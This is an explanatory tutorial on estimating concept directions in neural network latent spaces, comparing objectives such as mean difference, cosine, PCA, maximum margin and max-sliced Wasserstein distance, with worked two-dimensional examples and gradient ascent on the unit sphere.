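# Estimating a concept direction in a neural network's latent space by gradient ascent

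## What is a concept direction, and why look for it on the unit sphere?

A concept direction is a vector of length 1 in a neural network's latent space that represents a human concept such as "striped" or "truthful". Researchers use these vectors to check whether a concept is present in the network's internal state, and to change what the network does by pushing that state along the vector. To estimate a concept direction from data, they run inputs that show the concept and inputs that don't through the network, then look for the direction that best separates the two groups. "Best" can be defined in several ways, and the resulting vector depends on which definition they choose.

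Gradient ascent is one way to search for a concept direction. It needs an objective, a number that measures how good a candidate vector is. It computes which small change to the vector raises that number fastest, makes the change, and repeats.

### Encodings and a picture in two dimensions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each unit in a layer outputs one number, so a layer of 64 units turns a photograph into a list of 64 numbers. That list is the photograph's encoding at that layer, and the layer's latent space is the space that contains all such encodings. The latent space of a middle layer in a current language model has several thousand dimensions.

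An analyst defines the concept with two sets of inputs: examples, which show it, and non-examples, which do not. For "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, suggest photographs of striped objects as examples and random photographs as non-examples. The sets can be small, since some of their experiments used 30 images from a search engine.

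Suppose a layer had only two units, so that every encoding is a point on a plane. Three striped photographs land at (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3), and three others at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The striped ones are further up and to the right, which is roughly the direction of the vector (0.6, 0.8). We can measure how far a point lies in that direction with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of (5, 3) with (0.6, 0.8) is 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. Because (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, 5.4 is also the distance the point reaches along that direction, called its projection. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Here it is about 0.93, for an angle of 22 degrees. Moving the photograph out to (10, 6) would double the dot product but leave the cosine unchanged.

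| Encoding | Dot product with (1, 0) | With (0, 1) | With (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Striped (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Striped (5, 3) | 5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Not striped (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Not striped (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Not striped (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Gap between the two averages | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The vector in the last column is the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length 1. The striped photographs average (4, 4) and the others average (1, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). No other vector of length 1 produces a larger gap.

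The gradient of an objective is the vector that points in the direction of its steepest increase. For the gap between averages, the gradient is (3, 4) at every point, but for most objectives it changes from point to point.

All three arrows in the table separate the striped photographs from the rest without a mistake, although the first two are perpendicular. Even in two dimensions, then, separating the groups isn't enough to determine the direction, so which one we get depends on the objective.

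### The assumption that a concept is a direction

Estimating a concept direction is worthwhile only if the network stores the concept in a way that a single direction can capture. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide it into two parts. The first is that the projection of an encoding onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second is that adding a multiple of the direction to the encoding changes the network's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every concept works like this and an encoding is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while in the weak version only some concepts do. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right given the counterexamples.

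*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction can run from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday. The most instructive case is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a linear rule that identified whether a square held a white or a black stone, and it was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they looked instead for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had represented the board by whose stone was on each square, not by the stone's colour. A failure to find a direction may therefore have more to do with how the analyst defined the concept than with the network. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear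 representation only makes sense for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) gives two conditions that must hold for a vector to represent a concept faithfully. First, the encodings of different concepts must be linearly separable, meaning that a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can separate them. Second, the encodings of one concept must be uniform enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning.

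The first condition is easy to meet because sixty points in a space of several thousand dimensions can almost always be separated by a hyperplane, however they are labeled. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector, so they repeat the estimate, typically 500 times, with fresh batches of random images and discard any concept whose results are inconsistent across these runs. Separation is informative only when it also holds for inputs that were not used in the estimate.

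The second condition gets less attention. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, the encodings of "even number" may well form five clusters in different places, one for each even digit, and an arrow towards their average may not point at any of them. Walker tested both conditions on a digit classifier with a 64-unit layer, treating each digit as a concept. Vectors from one digit to another had more influence on the network's output where the boundary between the two was simple and, in most comparisons, where the encodings were more regular. These results support the conditions, but the setting was favourable because the network was trained only to tell these ten concepts apart.

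### From attribute vectors to concept activation vectors

The idea of a concept direction grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The pattern was inconsistent, but Lee and colleagues report that one popular set of word vectors gave correct answers to 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

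In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to pictures. They trained a generative model, which compresses a photograph into an encoding and then rebuilds the photograph from it, on 202,599 faces. The faces came with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs", which they did not use in training. Afterwards they averaged the encodings of the faces with an attribute and subtracted the average of those without it, the same mean difference as for the striped photographs. They called the result a visual attribute vector. Adding the "bangs" vector to a face's encoding and rebuilding the picture gave the same face with bangs, in matching hair colour. The vectors also included features that tend to accompany an attribute, so adding the "man" vector also added a moustache.

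A year later, *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) used such vectors to measure attributes as well as edit them. It scored a face's smile by taking the dot product of a "smile vector" with the face's encoding, then classified the face by applying a threshold to the score. Classifiers built this way were right 86 per cent of the time with one generative model and 84 per cent with another, averaged over the 40 attributes, against 87 per cent for the best purpose-built system in the comparison. The average makes the method look better than it is, because many attributes are rare and a classifier that nearly always outputs "no" does well on those. On "male", which applies to 42 per cent of the faces, the method was right about 80 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the best purpose-built system.

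Kim and colleagues applied the approach to classification networks and gave the vectors the name most people now use, concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is perpendicular to a hyperplane that separates the encodings of examples from those of non-examples, and it points toward the examples. To find it, the analyst trains a linear classifier on the two groups and uses its weights as the CAV. An attribute vector is computed from two averages instead, so it can point in a different direction from the CAV.

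*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) combines the two lines of work. It represents face attributes as vectors in a generative model's latent space, as in the earlier work, but it gets each vector from a linear classifier and scales it to length 1.

### Reading a concept and changing it

White's smile score is an example of probing, which uses a direction to detect a concept in an encoding. Adding the smile vector to a face is an example of steering, which moves an encoding along a direction to change what the network does next. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define both for a language model using the same unit vector w. The probe score of an encoding h is the dot product of w and h. Steering replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the steering strength. The best vector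 for probing may not be the best one for steering.

A successful probe shows that the encoding contains information about a concept, but it takes an intervention to show whether the network uses that information. Kim and colleagues use CAVs for a small intervention of this kind. They calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" would change if the encoding of a zebra photograph moved a tiny distance along the "striped" direction, and then find the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

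That rate of change involves a gradient, as do the saliency maps in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2019), which show the pixels that matter most to a concept score. In both cases, the concept vector is fixed, and the gradient describes the effect of changing the encoding or the picture. Estimating a direction by gradient ascent instead keeps the encodings fixed and changes the vector.

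### Why length 1?

Doubling a vector doubles its dot product with every other vector. If we replace (0.6, 0.8) with (1.2, 1.6), the gap between the striped photographs and the others grows from 5 to 10, and with (6, 8) it grows to 50. The longer vectors don't separate the photographs any better, because the photographs stay in the same order and the same boundary divides them once we scale the threshold by the same factor. Since we can always widen the gap by lengthening the vector, no vector has the largest gap unless we limit the length.

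Without a limit on the vector's length, gradient ascent keeps increasing the objective even as the direction settles. If we start at (1, 0) and add one tenth of the gradient (3, 4) at each step, the vector after 10 steps is (4, 4), which points 45 degrees above the horizontal. After 100 steps it is (31, 40), at 52 degrees, close to the mean difference at 53 degrees. By then the vector is about 50 units long, but the objective is still increasing as fast as it did at the start, so we can't use its value to tell when to stop.

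Fixing the vector's length ensures that a maximum exists. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) gives the general result that, among all vectors of length λ, the one pointing the same way as a given vector has the largest dot product with it, equal to λ times the given vector's length. With λ set to 1 and the mean difference as the given vector, the best direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gap is 5. *Educational Cone Model in Embedding Vector Spaces* (2025) uses a similar derivation for pairs of encodings. Under the unit-length condition, the best direction is the average of the pairwise differences, scaled to length 1, so it can be computed without a numerical search.

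The vectors of length 1 form the unit sphere. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and a single angle specifies a direction. In d dimensions, specifying a direction takes d − 1 numbers. For the striped photographs, the gap at angle θ is 5 cos(θ − 53°). It is largest at 53°, where it equals 5, falls to zero a quarter turn away, and reaches −5 at the opposite point, where the direction represents "not striped".

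Not every objective needs the unit-length constraint. An objective built on cosines ignores length, so the constraint only picks one vector from each set of vectors that point the same way. An objective can also control the length itself, as Walker's does by penalising dot products that stray from 1. A standard length is still useful when applying the vector. If u has length L, adding a times u to an encoding raises its dot product with u by aL², which is exactly a when L is 1. Without a standard length, two steering experiments with the same a may push encodings by very different amounts.

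*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines a yes-or-no concept as a unit vector and models the differences between encodings, after a suitable mapping, as directions scattered around it on the sphere. Restricting the concept to unit length discards the length of the mean difference, which measures how far apart the two groups are. That length was 5 for the striped photographs, and an analyst who wants to push an encoding by that distance has to store it separately.

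### What remains to choose

Restricting the search to the unit sphere fixes only the arrow's length. Its direction still depends on four choices. The first is the objective. Maximizing the average gap gives the arrow at 53 degrees, while an objective based only on the worst-separated photographs would give the one at 45. The second is the search procedure, including its starting point, step size and stopping rule. The unconstrained climb above was also at 45 degrees after ten steps, because it had not finished. The third is the scaling of the encodings. If the second unit's outputs were ten times as large, the mean difference would be (3, 40) and its direction would be 86 degrees, although the photographs and the concept would be the same. The fourth is the set of examples. Without the striped photograph at (5, 3), the direction of the mean difference would be 61 degrees instead of 53.

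## What does it mean to maximise distance, and which vector does each objective pick?

A unit vector and an encoding are both points in latent space, so we can measure the distance between them. The most direct reading of "maximise distance" is to put the vector far from the non-examples and close to the examples. We could also compare angles, or project both groups onto the vector and measure how far apart the projections are. These objectives can give perpendicular vectors.

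Suppose we pair each of three examples of a concept with a non-example, such as the same question with a true and a false answer, and subtract the non-example's encoding from the example's. The three differences are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). One could defend the first axis as the concept direction because two of the three pairs differ along it, or the second because the third pair differs along it by ten times as much. The objectives below give directions at angles from 0 to 90 degrees to the first axis.

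### Squared distance

For a unit vector v and an encoding x,

‖v − x‖² = 1 + ‖x‖² − 2 v·x.

For a unit vector v, the squared distance to x is ‖v − x‖² = 1 + ‖x‖² − 2 v·x. Only the dot product depends on v, so a larger distance from x means a smaller dot product with x. The objective is the average squared distance from v to the non-examples minus the average squared distance from v to the examples. If x̄ is the average example and ȳ the average non-example, this equals a constant plus 2 v·(x̄ − ȳ). The dot product v·(x̄ − ȳ) is the gap between the two averages along v, so maximising the objective gives the normalised mean difference whenever the averages differ. For the three pairs, the differences add up to (2, 10), which lies at 78.7 degrees. The third pair has the most influence on this direction because its difference is the longest.

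Moving away from the non-examples while ignoring the examples gives −ȳ, scaled to length 1, which can be a very bad answer. The three photographs without stripes in the earlier example averaged (1, 0), so the vector would be (−1, 0). This vector points away from stripes, since the striped photographs have projections of −3, −4 and −5 on it, while the others have 0, −1 and −2.

This failure is likely in real networks. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that activations are not centred at zero, and treats each one as the sum of a component that all words share and a component specific to the word. The average of a varied set of non-examples is mostly the shared component, so the negative of that average points away from both examples and non-examples. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels whatever the two groups share.

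*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls the mean difference the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method, which runs a language model on each prompt twice, once with a positive completion and once with a negative one. It records the encoding of the last token (a word or piece of a word) at a chosen layer each time, takes the difference between the two encodings, and averages the differences over all the prompts. The pairing doesn't affect the result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages however we match the inputs. It may still help in choosing the data, since two completions of one prompt share most of their content.

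*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* describes a weighted version, which first subtracts the average encoding of neutral prompts. It then weights each prompt by how much more probability the model's output gives to one concept than to the opposing one, so prompts that clearly bring out a concept count for more. The weights change the vector, but the objective is still a dot product with a fixed vector, so the maximiser is still that vector scaled to length 1. The same argument works when we replace the linear projection with a nonlinear function of the encoding. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) uses it for functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between two points. Among such functions of length 1, the one with the largest gap between the two groups' averages is a multiple of the difference between the groups' mean functions.

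### Distance without the square

Maximising plain distance instead of squared distance changes the vector. The gradient of ‖v − x‖ with respect to v is (v − x)/‖v − x‖, which has length 1 however far away x is. The part along v only changes v's length, so on the sphere only the term −x/‖v − x‖ can change v's direction. Under squared distance, an encoding ten times as long as another has ten times the effect on v's direction. Under plain distance, the two have about the same effect, provided both are far from v.

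At the maximum, these pulls must balance, which means that v lies on the same line as

average of x/‖v − x‖ over the examples − average of y/‖v − y‖ over the non-examples.

The distances also depend on v, so we can't calculate v directly from the formula. We have to guess v, compute the pulls, adjust v and repeat.

When ‖x‖ is much larger than 1, the distance ‖v − x‖ is approximately ‖x‖ minus the cosine of the angle between v and x, with an error of at most roughly 1/(2‖x‖). For example, a layer of 4,096 units with outputs of around 1 in size has encodings of length about 64, so the error is below 0.01. Maximising plain distance in such a layer is in effect maximising a difference of cosines. When ‖x‖ is much smaller than 1, the distance is close to 1 − v·x, so maximising plain distance again picks the mean difference.

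For the three pairs, the direction that plain distance picks depends on the scale of the encodings. We place the non-examples at the origin, so the differences are the encodings of the examples. Plain distance then gives (1, 0), at 0 degrees, because two of the examples have length exactly 1 and the vector can match them exactly. Multiplying every encoding by 100 changes the angle to 26.4 degrees, and dividing every encoding by 1,000 changes it to 78.8 degrees. The concept stays the same when only the units change, which is a good reason to check how long the encodings are before using plain distance.

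### Cosine

The cosine between a unit vector v and an encoding x is the dot product of v with x/‖x‖, the encoding scaled to length 1. So the v that maximises the average cosine with the examples minus the average cosine with the non-examples is again given by a formula. It is the average of the unit-length examples minus the average of the unit-length non-examples, with the difference scaled to length 1.

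This can differ a lot from the mean difference. In the striped photograph example, the two averages are (0.69, 0.69) for the striped photographs and (0.63, 0.18) for the others. Their difference is (0.06, 0.51), which lies at 83 degrees, while the mean difference lies at 53. The first unit's output averages 4 for the striped photographs and 1 for the others, but scaling each encoding to length 1 removes almost all of that difference because both groups point mostly to the right.

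Researchers more often apply the cosine to paired differences than to the encodings themselves. Our three differences, scaled to length 1, are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which lies at 26.6 degrees. Each pair now counts equally, so the two that agree outweigh the third. The result now also depends on how we pair the photographs. If we pair the striped photographs with the others in the table's order, every difference is (3, 4) and the cosine objective gives 53.1 degrees. If we reverse the order of the photographs without stripes, it gives 51.9 degrees.

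A statistical argument leads to the same vector. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* treats the unit-length differences as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped onto the sphere. Its density at a unit vector u is proportional to exp(κ v·u), where v is the concept direction and κ controls how tightly the draws cluster around it. The log-likelihood of the sample is κ times the dot product of v with the sum of the draws, plus a term that doesn't depend on v. The v that maximises it is that sum, scaled to length 1.

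The paper computed this vector and the mean difference for two concepts, truthfulness and utility, in the LLaMA-2 language models. Even with only six question-and-answer pairs, the two vectors were much closer to each other than to a vector from principal component analysis (discussed below). The paper suggests this may be because encodings in such models lie in a narrow cone. A simpler condition would be enough, because the two vectors agree, apart from sampling noise, whenever the length of a difference is unrelated to its direction. In our three pairs, the two vectors are 52 degrees apart because length and direction are perfectly related. A few lines of code are enough to check for such a relationship in real data.

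The maximum of the cosine objective is the length of the average unit difference, and its square is the average cosine over all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. For our three differences, the maximum is 0.75, and it would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the training differences have higher cosines with one another. The maximum needs no extra computation, and a low value is a sign that no single direction describes the data well.

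Walker also uses unit-length differences, taken between neighbouring encodings on either side of the boundary between two concepts, and describes his aim as maximising cosine similarity. The loss he minimises is |1 − v·n|, where n is one of these differences. The best v depends on whether the code includes a line that scales v back to length 1. If it does, v·n can't be greater than 1, so the absolute value has no effect and the best v is again the normalised sum. If the length of v is free, the best v can be different. The vector (1, 1) has a dot product of exactly 1 with all three of our unit differences, so its loss is zero, and it lies at 45 degrees instead of 26.6.

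Walker also plotted how his cosine loss and a linear classifier's loss change as the vector rotates away from its best position. The classifier's loss stayed low over a fair range of angles, while the cosine loss rose more sharply. That makes sense because many directions can separate two groups without a mistake, but only one has the highest average cosine.

### Squared projection

Another option is to maximise the average of (v·d)² over the differences d. This equals v·Mv, where M is the average of ddᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of d. The maximiser is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction M stretches the most without turning. This is principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences, without first subtracting their mean.

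For the three pairs, the sum of the squared projections at angle θ is 2 cos²θ + 100 sin²θ, which is largest at 90 degrees, exactly on the second axis. The two pairs that agree have no influence on this answer. Because the projections are squared, a difference ten times as long gets a hundred times the weight, so one unusual pair can determine the direction.

The more basic problem is that the objective doesn't determine the sign of v. Since (v·d)² is the same for v and −v, whether the vector points towards "truthful" or "untruthful" depends on details of the software. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* reports an experiment with 15 pieces of text that a LLaMA-2 model would most likely continue with the word "king". Adding a "male to female" vector should make "queen" more likely relative to "king". The vector from the cosine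 objective did this, but the PCA vector had the opposite effect. The same happened with a "lowercase to uppercase" vector, which should have favoured "King".

Reversing the sign would fix both results, and the analyst can choose the sign in advance by keeping the one that gives a positive dot product with the mean difference. A third test suggests that the sign was not the only problem. A "French to Spanish" vector should affect neither comparison, but the PCA version pushed the model towards "King", and reversing it would presumably push the model the other way.

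### The worst-separated pair

All the objectives so far add up contributions from every encoding. We can instead maximise the smallest projection v·d, which comes from the pair that the vector separates least. This gives the maximum-margin direction. At angle θ, the short differences have a projection of cos θ and the long one has a projection of 10 sin θ. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which happens at 5.7 degrees.

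The longest difference has little effect on the angle of the maximum-margin direction because a slight tilt towards a long difference is enough to reach a given projection. Tilting further would reduce the projections of the short differences. If we lengthen the third difference to (0, 20), the maximum-margin direction moves away from it, to 2.9 degrees, while the mean difference moves towards it, to 84.3 degrees.

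Without pairs, the objective is the lowest projection of any example minus the highest projection of any non-example. If we stretch a rubber band around each group of points, the best direction runs along the shortest line between the two bands. For the striped photographs, this line is at 45 degrees and the gap is 4.95, compared with 4.6 along the mean difference.

There is no formula for this vector. But if some direction separates the groups, the problem is equivalent to a convex one, in which any local optimum is also the global one. Standard solvers for support vector machines, the classifiers built on this idea, then find the unique answer. Only a few encodings determine the vector, so one mislabeled photograph can change its direction. If that photograph lies inside the other group, no direction leaves a positive gap and the guarantee no longer holds. The maximum margin is therefore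 risky for concept labels, which are rarely free of errors.

### The max-sliced Wasserstein distance

The mean difference compares only the averages of the two groups of encodings, which can be equal even when the groups differ. A more thorough objective compares the whole distributions of their projections. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu et al., 2019) introduced one for training image generators, where the two groups are real and generated images.

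It builds on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we would have to move the points of one group, at the least total cost, to turn it into the other. With thousands of dimensions, this is expensive to compute and takes an enormous number of samples to estimate. On a line it is easy. We project both groups onto v, sort each list of projections, and pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Writing x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th lowest projections of the examples and non-examples, the squared distance along v is

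W²(v) = average over i of (x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎)².

The max-sliced Wasserstein distance is the largest value of W(v) over all unit vectors v, and the vector that attains it would be our concept direction. If the groups differ in size, we compare their quantiles instead of individual points.

Deshpande and colleagues looked for the best direction because random ones are inefficient. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one in which two groups differ, so the groups look nearly identical along it. In their experiments on pictures of faces and bedrooms, a generator trained with one optimised direction produced images at least as good as those from a generator trained with 10,000 random directions.

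#### When the groups differ by a shift

Suppose the examples are the non-examples shifted by a fixed vector s. Every projection onto v then shifts by v·s, so the sorted order stays the same. Each sorted pair therefore differs by v·s, and W²(v) = (v·s)². This is largest when v points along s, which is the mean difference, or in the opposite direction, so the sign is again undetermined.

The striped photographs are one such case. Adding (3, 4) to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1) gives (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 3). Along (0.6, 0.8), the sorted projections are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the original points and 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8 for the shifted ones, so all three gaps are 5. No direction gives a larger gap, so sorting and pairing the projections picks the same direction as the mean difference.

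In general, the average of some squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. Applied to the gaps, this gives

W²(v) = (v·(x̄ − ȳ))² + variance of the gaps,

because sorting doesn't change the average gap. The first term is the squared version of the mean-difference objective. The second is zero for a pure shift and grows as the two groups differ in spread or shape along v. It follows that W along the mean difference is at least ‖x̄ − ȳ‖, a lower bound that Deshpande and colleagues also prove. The mean difference can be the wrong answer to this problem, but it is never a terrible one unless the averages nearly coincide.

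#### When they differ only in spread

*Distributional Sliced-Wasserstein and Applications to Generative Modeling* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the two groups have the same average. Both are normally distributed and centred on the origin, so the mean difference is the zero vector, which has no direction. One group has a variance of 2 in every direction, and the other has a variance of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

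For two such clouds, W(v) is the difference between their standard deviations along v. This is √5 − √2, about 0.82, on the first axis and √2 − 1, about 0.41, on the second. The max-sliced objective therefore gives the first axis and leaves out the second, although the clouds also differ along it. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to fix this shortcoming, so their method searches for a distribution of directions and penalises directions that are close together. With a strong penalty, it found both axes.

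A difference in spread may not be a concept. Along the first axis, the second cloud extends further in both directions, so no threshold on the projection can separate the two clouds, and moving an encoding along that axis doesn't obviously add anything to it. If the striped photographs came from a wider variety of scenes than the others, the max-sliced objective might return a direction for scenery instead of stripes. I consider sensitivity to spread as much a risk as an advantage for concepts in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, where a larger projection means more of the concept.

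#### Why it needs a search

The sorted order depends on v, so the pairs change as v turns. While the pairs stay the same, the problem is the squared-projection problem for those pairs, and its solution is an eigenvector. But moving to that eigenvector can reorder the projections and produce new pairs. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the general problem has no easy solution.

The main danger is that gradient ascent stops at a false peak, and W(v) has one even for the two clouds. Their standard deviations are equal at 60 degrees from the first axis, so W(v) is zero there. An ascent that starts more than 60 degrees from the first axis, as one in three do, ends on the second axis, where W(v) is about half its maximum.

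The maximum is harder to find in higher dimensions. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the objective as neither convex nor smooth. It proves that a simple gradient method gets close to a point where the objective is nearly flat, but that point may be only a local maximum. It also adapts an algorithm that finds the global maximum, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules it out for a language model's latent space. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Wang, Boedihardjo and Xie, 2024) studies a version with curved projections, which can separate an inner ring of points from an outer ring when no straight projection can. It proves that computing this version exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can be fast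 in every case unless P = NP, and reports that how well gradient search works depends heavily on the starting guess.

People still use gradient ascent in practice. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, use the objective to compare predicted and observed rewards. They approximate the maximum by gradient ascent, scaling the vector back to length 1 after each step. They warn that the gradients a model learns from can be biased, because the search picks the direction using the same sample on which it then measures the gap.

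Sample size is also a concern. Debes and Tuytelaars bound the error in the distance by a quantity that grows with d log n / n, for n samples in d dimensions. For 60 images and 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is about 280, so the bound is uninformative. Nietert and colleagues' bound depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, so it is better if the encodings occupy a small part of the space. With the data sets usual in this field, however, a search over all directions will find some large gaps by chance, so the analyst has to check the gap on new inputs.

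### Has anyone used it to find a concept?

There seems to be no published work that estimates a concept direction by maximising the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. A few methods come close.

In *Identifying the Instances Associated with Distribution Shifts Using the Max-Sliced Bures Divergence*, Brockmeier and colleagues (2021) applied a relative of this distance to encodings from Inception, an image classifier. The max-sliced Bures divergence replaces the sorted projections with a single number for each group, the root mean square of its projections. This makes it simple enough that an algorithm is guaranteed to find the best direction, even for large samples. For the two clouds of Nguyen and colleagues, it would give the same answer as the full distance. However, it misses any difference that doesn't show up in averages of squares, unless the encodings have already turned that difference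 into one that does. Brockmeier and colleagues used the best direction to find images that are over- or under-represented in a data set, not as a concept vector.

Two steering papers use the theory behind the Wasserstein distance without looking for a best direction. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) learns a map that turns the distribution of encodings of toxic sentences into that of non-toxic ones, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies the same theory to pairs of conditions such as refusal and compliance. If the two groups differ only by a shift, the best map adds the mean difference to every encoding, so ordinary steering is a special case. Otherwise, the map moves different encodings by different amounts, and no single vector can describe it.

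*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) also compares whole distributions, but along a fixed list of directions. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each encoding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method ranks the features by how much their distributions differ between two sets of images, and uses the sign of the difference between the averages to decide which set has more of each feature. In the benchmark, only a small share of the images in each set show the difference, for instance a few dogs with surfboards among many dogs. The method's descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the correct label, against 0.30 for a method based on captions. This is some evidence that comparing distributions helps when a concept is rare, but it doesn't show whether a free search over all directions would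 find the same features. *LatentDiff* also notes that the method may miss differences outside the dictionary.

Deshpande and colleagues offer a reason for the gap in the literature. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and used its weights as the direction, which was easier than maximising the max-sliced objective directly. In a two-dimensional example, this direction was very close to the true maximiser. Kim and colleagues call such weights a concept activation vector, so anyone who applied the max-sliced distance to concept vectors and took the same shortcut would end up with an existing method.

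### Formula or search

The table gives the angle for the three pairs under each objective. For the two Wasserstein and plain-distance rows, the non-examples are at the origin, so the max-sliced distance reduces to the squared projection. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' remark that PCA amounts to comparing the data with a single point at the origin.

| Objective | Maximiser | Angle | How to compute it |
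|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Mean difference, scaled to length 1 | 78.7° | Formula |
| Plain distance | No formula | 0° (towards 26.6° for long encodings) | Search |
| Cosine with the differences | Sum of unit-length differences, scaled to length 1 | 26.6° | Formula |
| Squared projection | Top eigenvector, sign undetermined | 90° | Eigenvector routine |
| Smallest projection | Maximum-margin direction | 5.7° | Convex solver |
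| Max-sliced Wasserstein | No formula, sign undetermined | 90° | Search, with false peaks |

Gradient ascent is unnecessary for the squared-distance and cosine objectives, because at best it approaches a vector that we can compute with one pass through the data. If it ends up anywhere else, the search has failed, so these objectives are useful for testing the code for the others. The eigenvector and the maximum-margin direction take more computation, but reliable standard routines exist for both, and a hand-written gradient ascent is trustworthy only if it matches their results.

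The remaining two objectives, plain distance and max-sliced distance, both require a search. In a large layer, though, the cosine formula gives nearly the same vector as maximising plain distance, so only the max-sliced distance has a maximiser that no formula or standard solver gives even approximately. When the averages differ, the mean difference is a sensible starting point for that search, because W there is already at least ‖x̄ − ȳ‖ and any further increase must come from a real or accidental difference in spread or shape.

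## How does gradient ascent move a vector over the sphere?

An ordinary gradient step takes a unit vector off the sphere, because part of the gradient usually points straight outwards or inwards. Gradient ascent on the sphere removes that part and then corrects the vector's length after every step. For an objective J and a step size η, the algorithm is:

1. Choose a unit vector v to start from.
2. Compute the gradient g of J at v.
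3. Remove the part of g along v. The rest, t = g − (v·g)v, is the tangent gradient.
4. Take a step to w = v + ηt.
5. Renormalise, which means replacing v with w/‖w‖.
6. Stop if t is short enough. Otherwise go back to line 2.

The tangent gradient is at right angles to v and points along the surface in the direction that increases J fastest. For the striped photographs, J is the gap between the two averages and g is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from v = (1, 0), we remove the part of g that lies along v, which is (3, 0), and keep t = (0, 4). With a step size of 0.1, w is (1, 0.4), and renormalising gives (0.93, 0.37), at 21.8 degrees. After ten steps the vector is within 0.1 degrees of the mean difference at 53.1 degrees. The unconstrained climb was still 8 degrees short after ten steps, because a step of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one.

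A tangent step turns the vector by arctan(η‖t‖), so no single step can turn it by 90 degrees or more.

The stopping rule has to use the tangent gradient t, because the full gradient g doesn't shrink to zero at a maximum on the sphere. In the example, g is (3, 4) even at the maximum. The ratio ‖t‖/‖g‖ is convenient to monitor because it equals the sine of the angle between v and g and doesn't depend on the units of J. A small ratio means that the search has settled, but not necessarily at a maximum, since t is also zero at minima and at saddle points, where J rises in some directions and falls in others.

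### Leaving out the projection

Many programs skip line 3 and renormalise v + ηg. Debes and Tuytelaars describe their search for a max-sliced direction in this way. To see what the shortcut does, we can split g into its two parts again:

v + ηg = (1 + η v·g)v + ηt.

If the bracket is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the direction. The result points the same way as a tangent step with step size η/(1 + η v·g), so the shortcut follows the same tangent gradient and only changes how far the vector moves. The step is shorter when v·g is positive and longer when it is negative. For an objective that ignores length, such as a cosine, v·g is zero and the two algorithms are identical.

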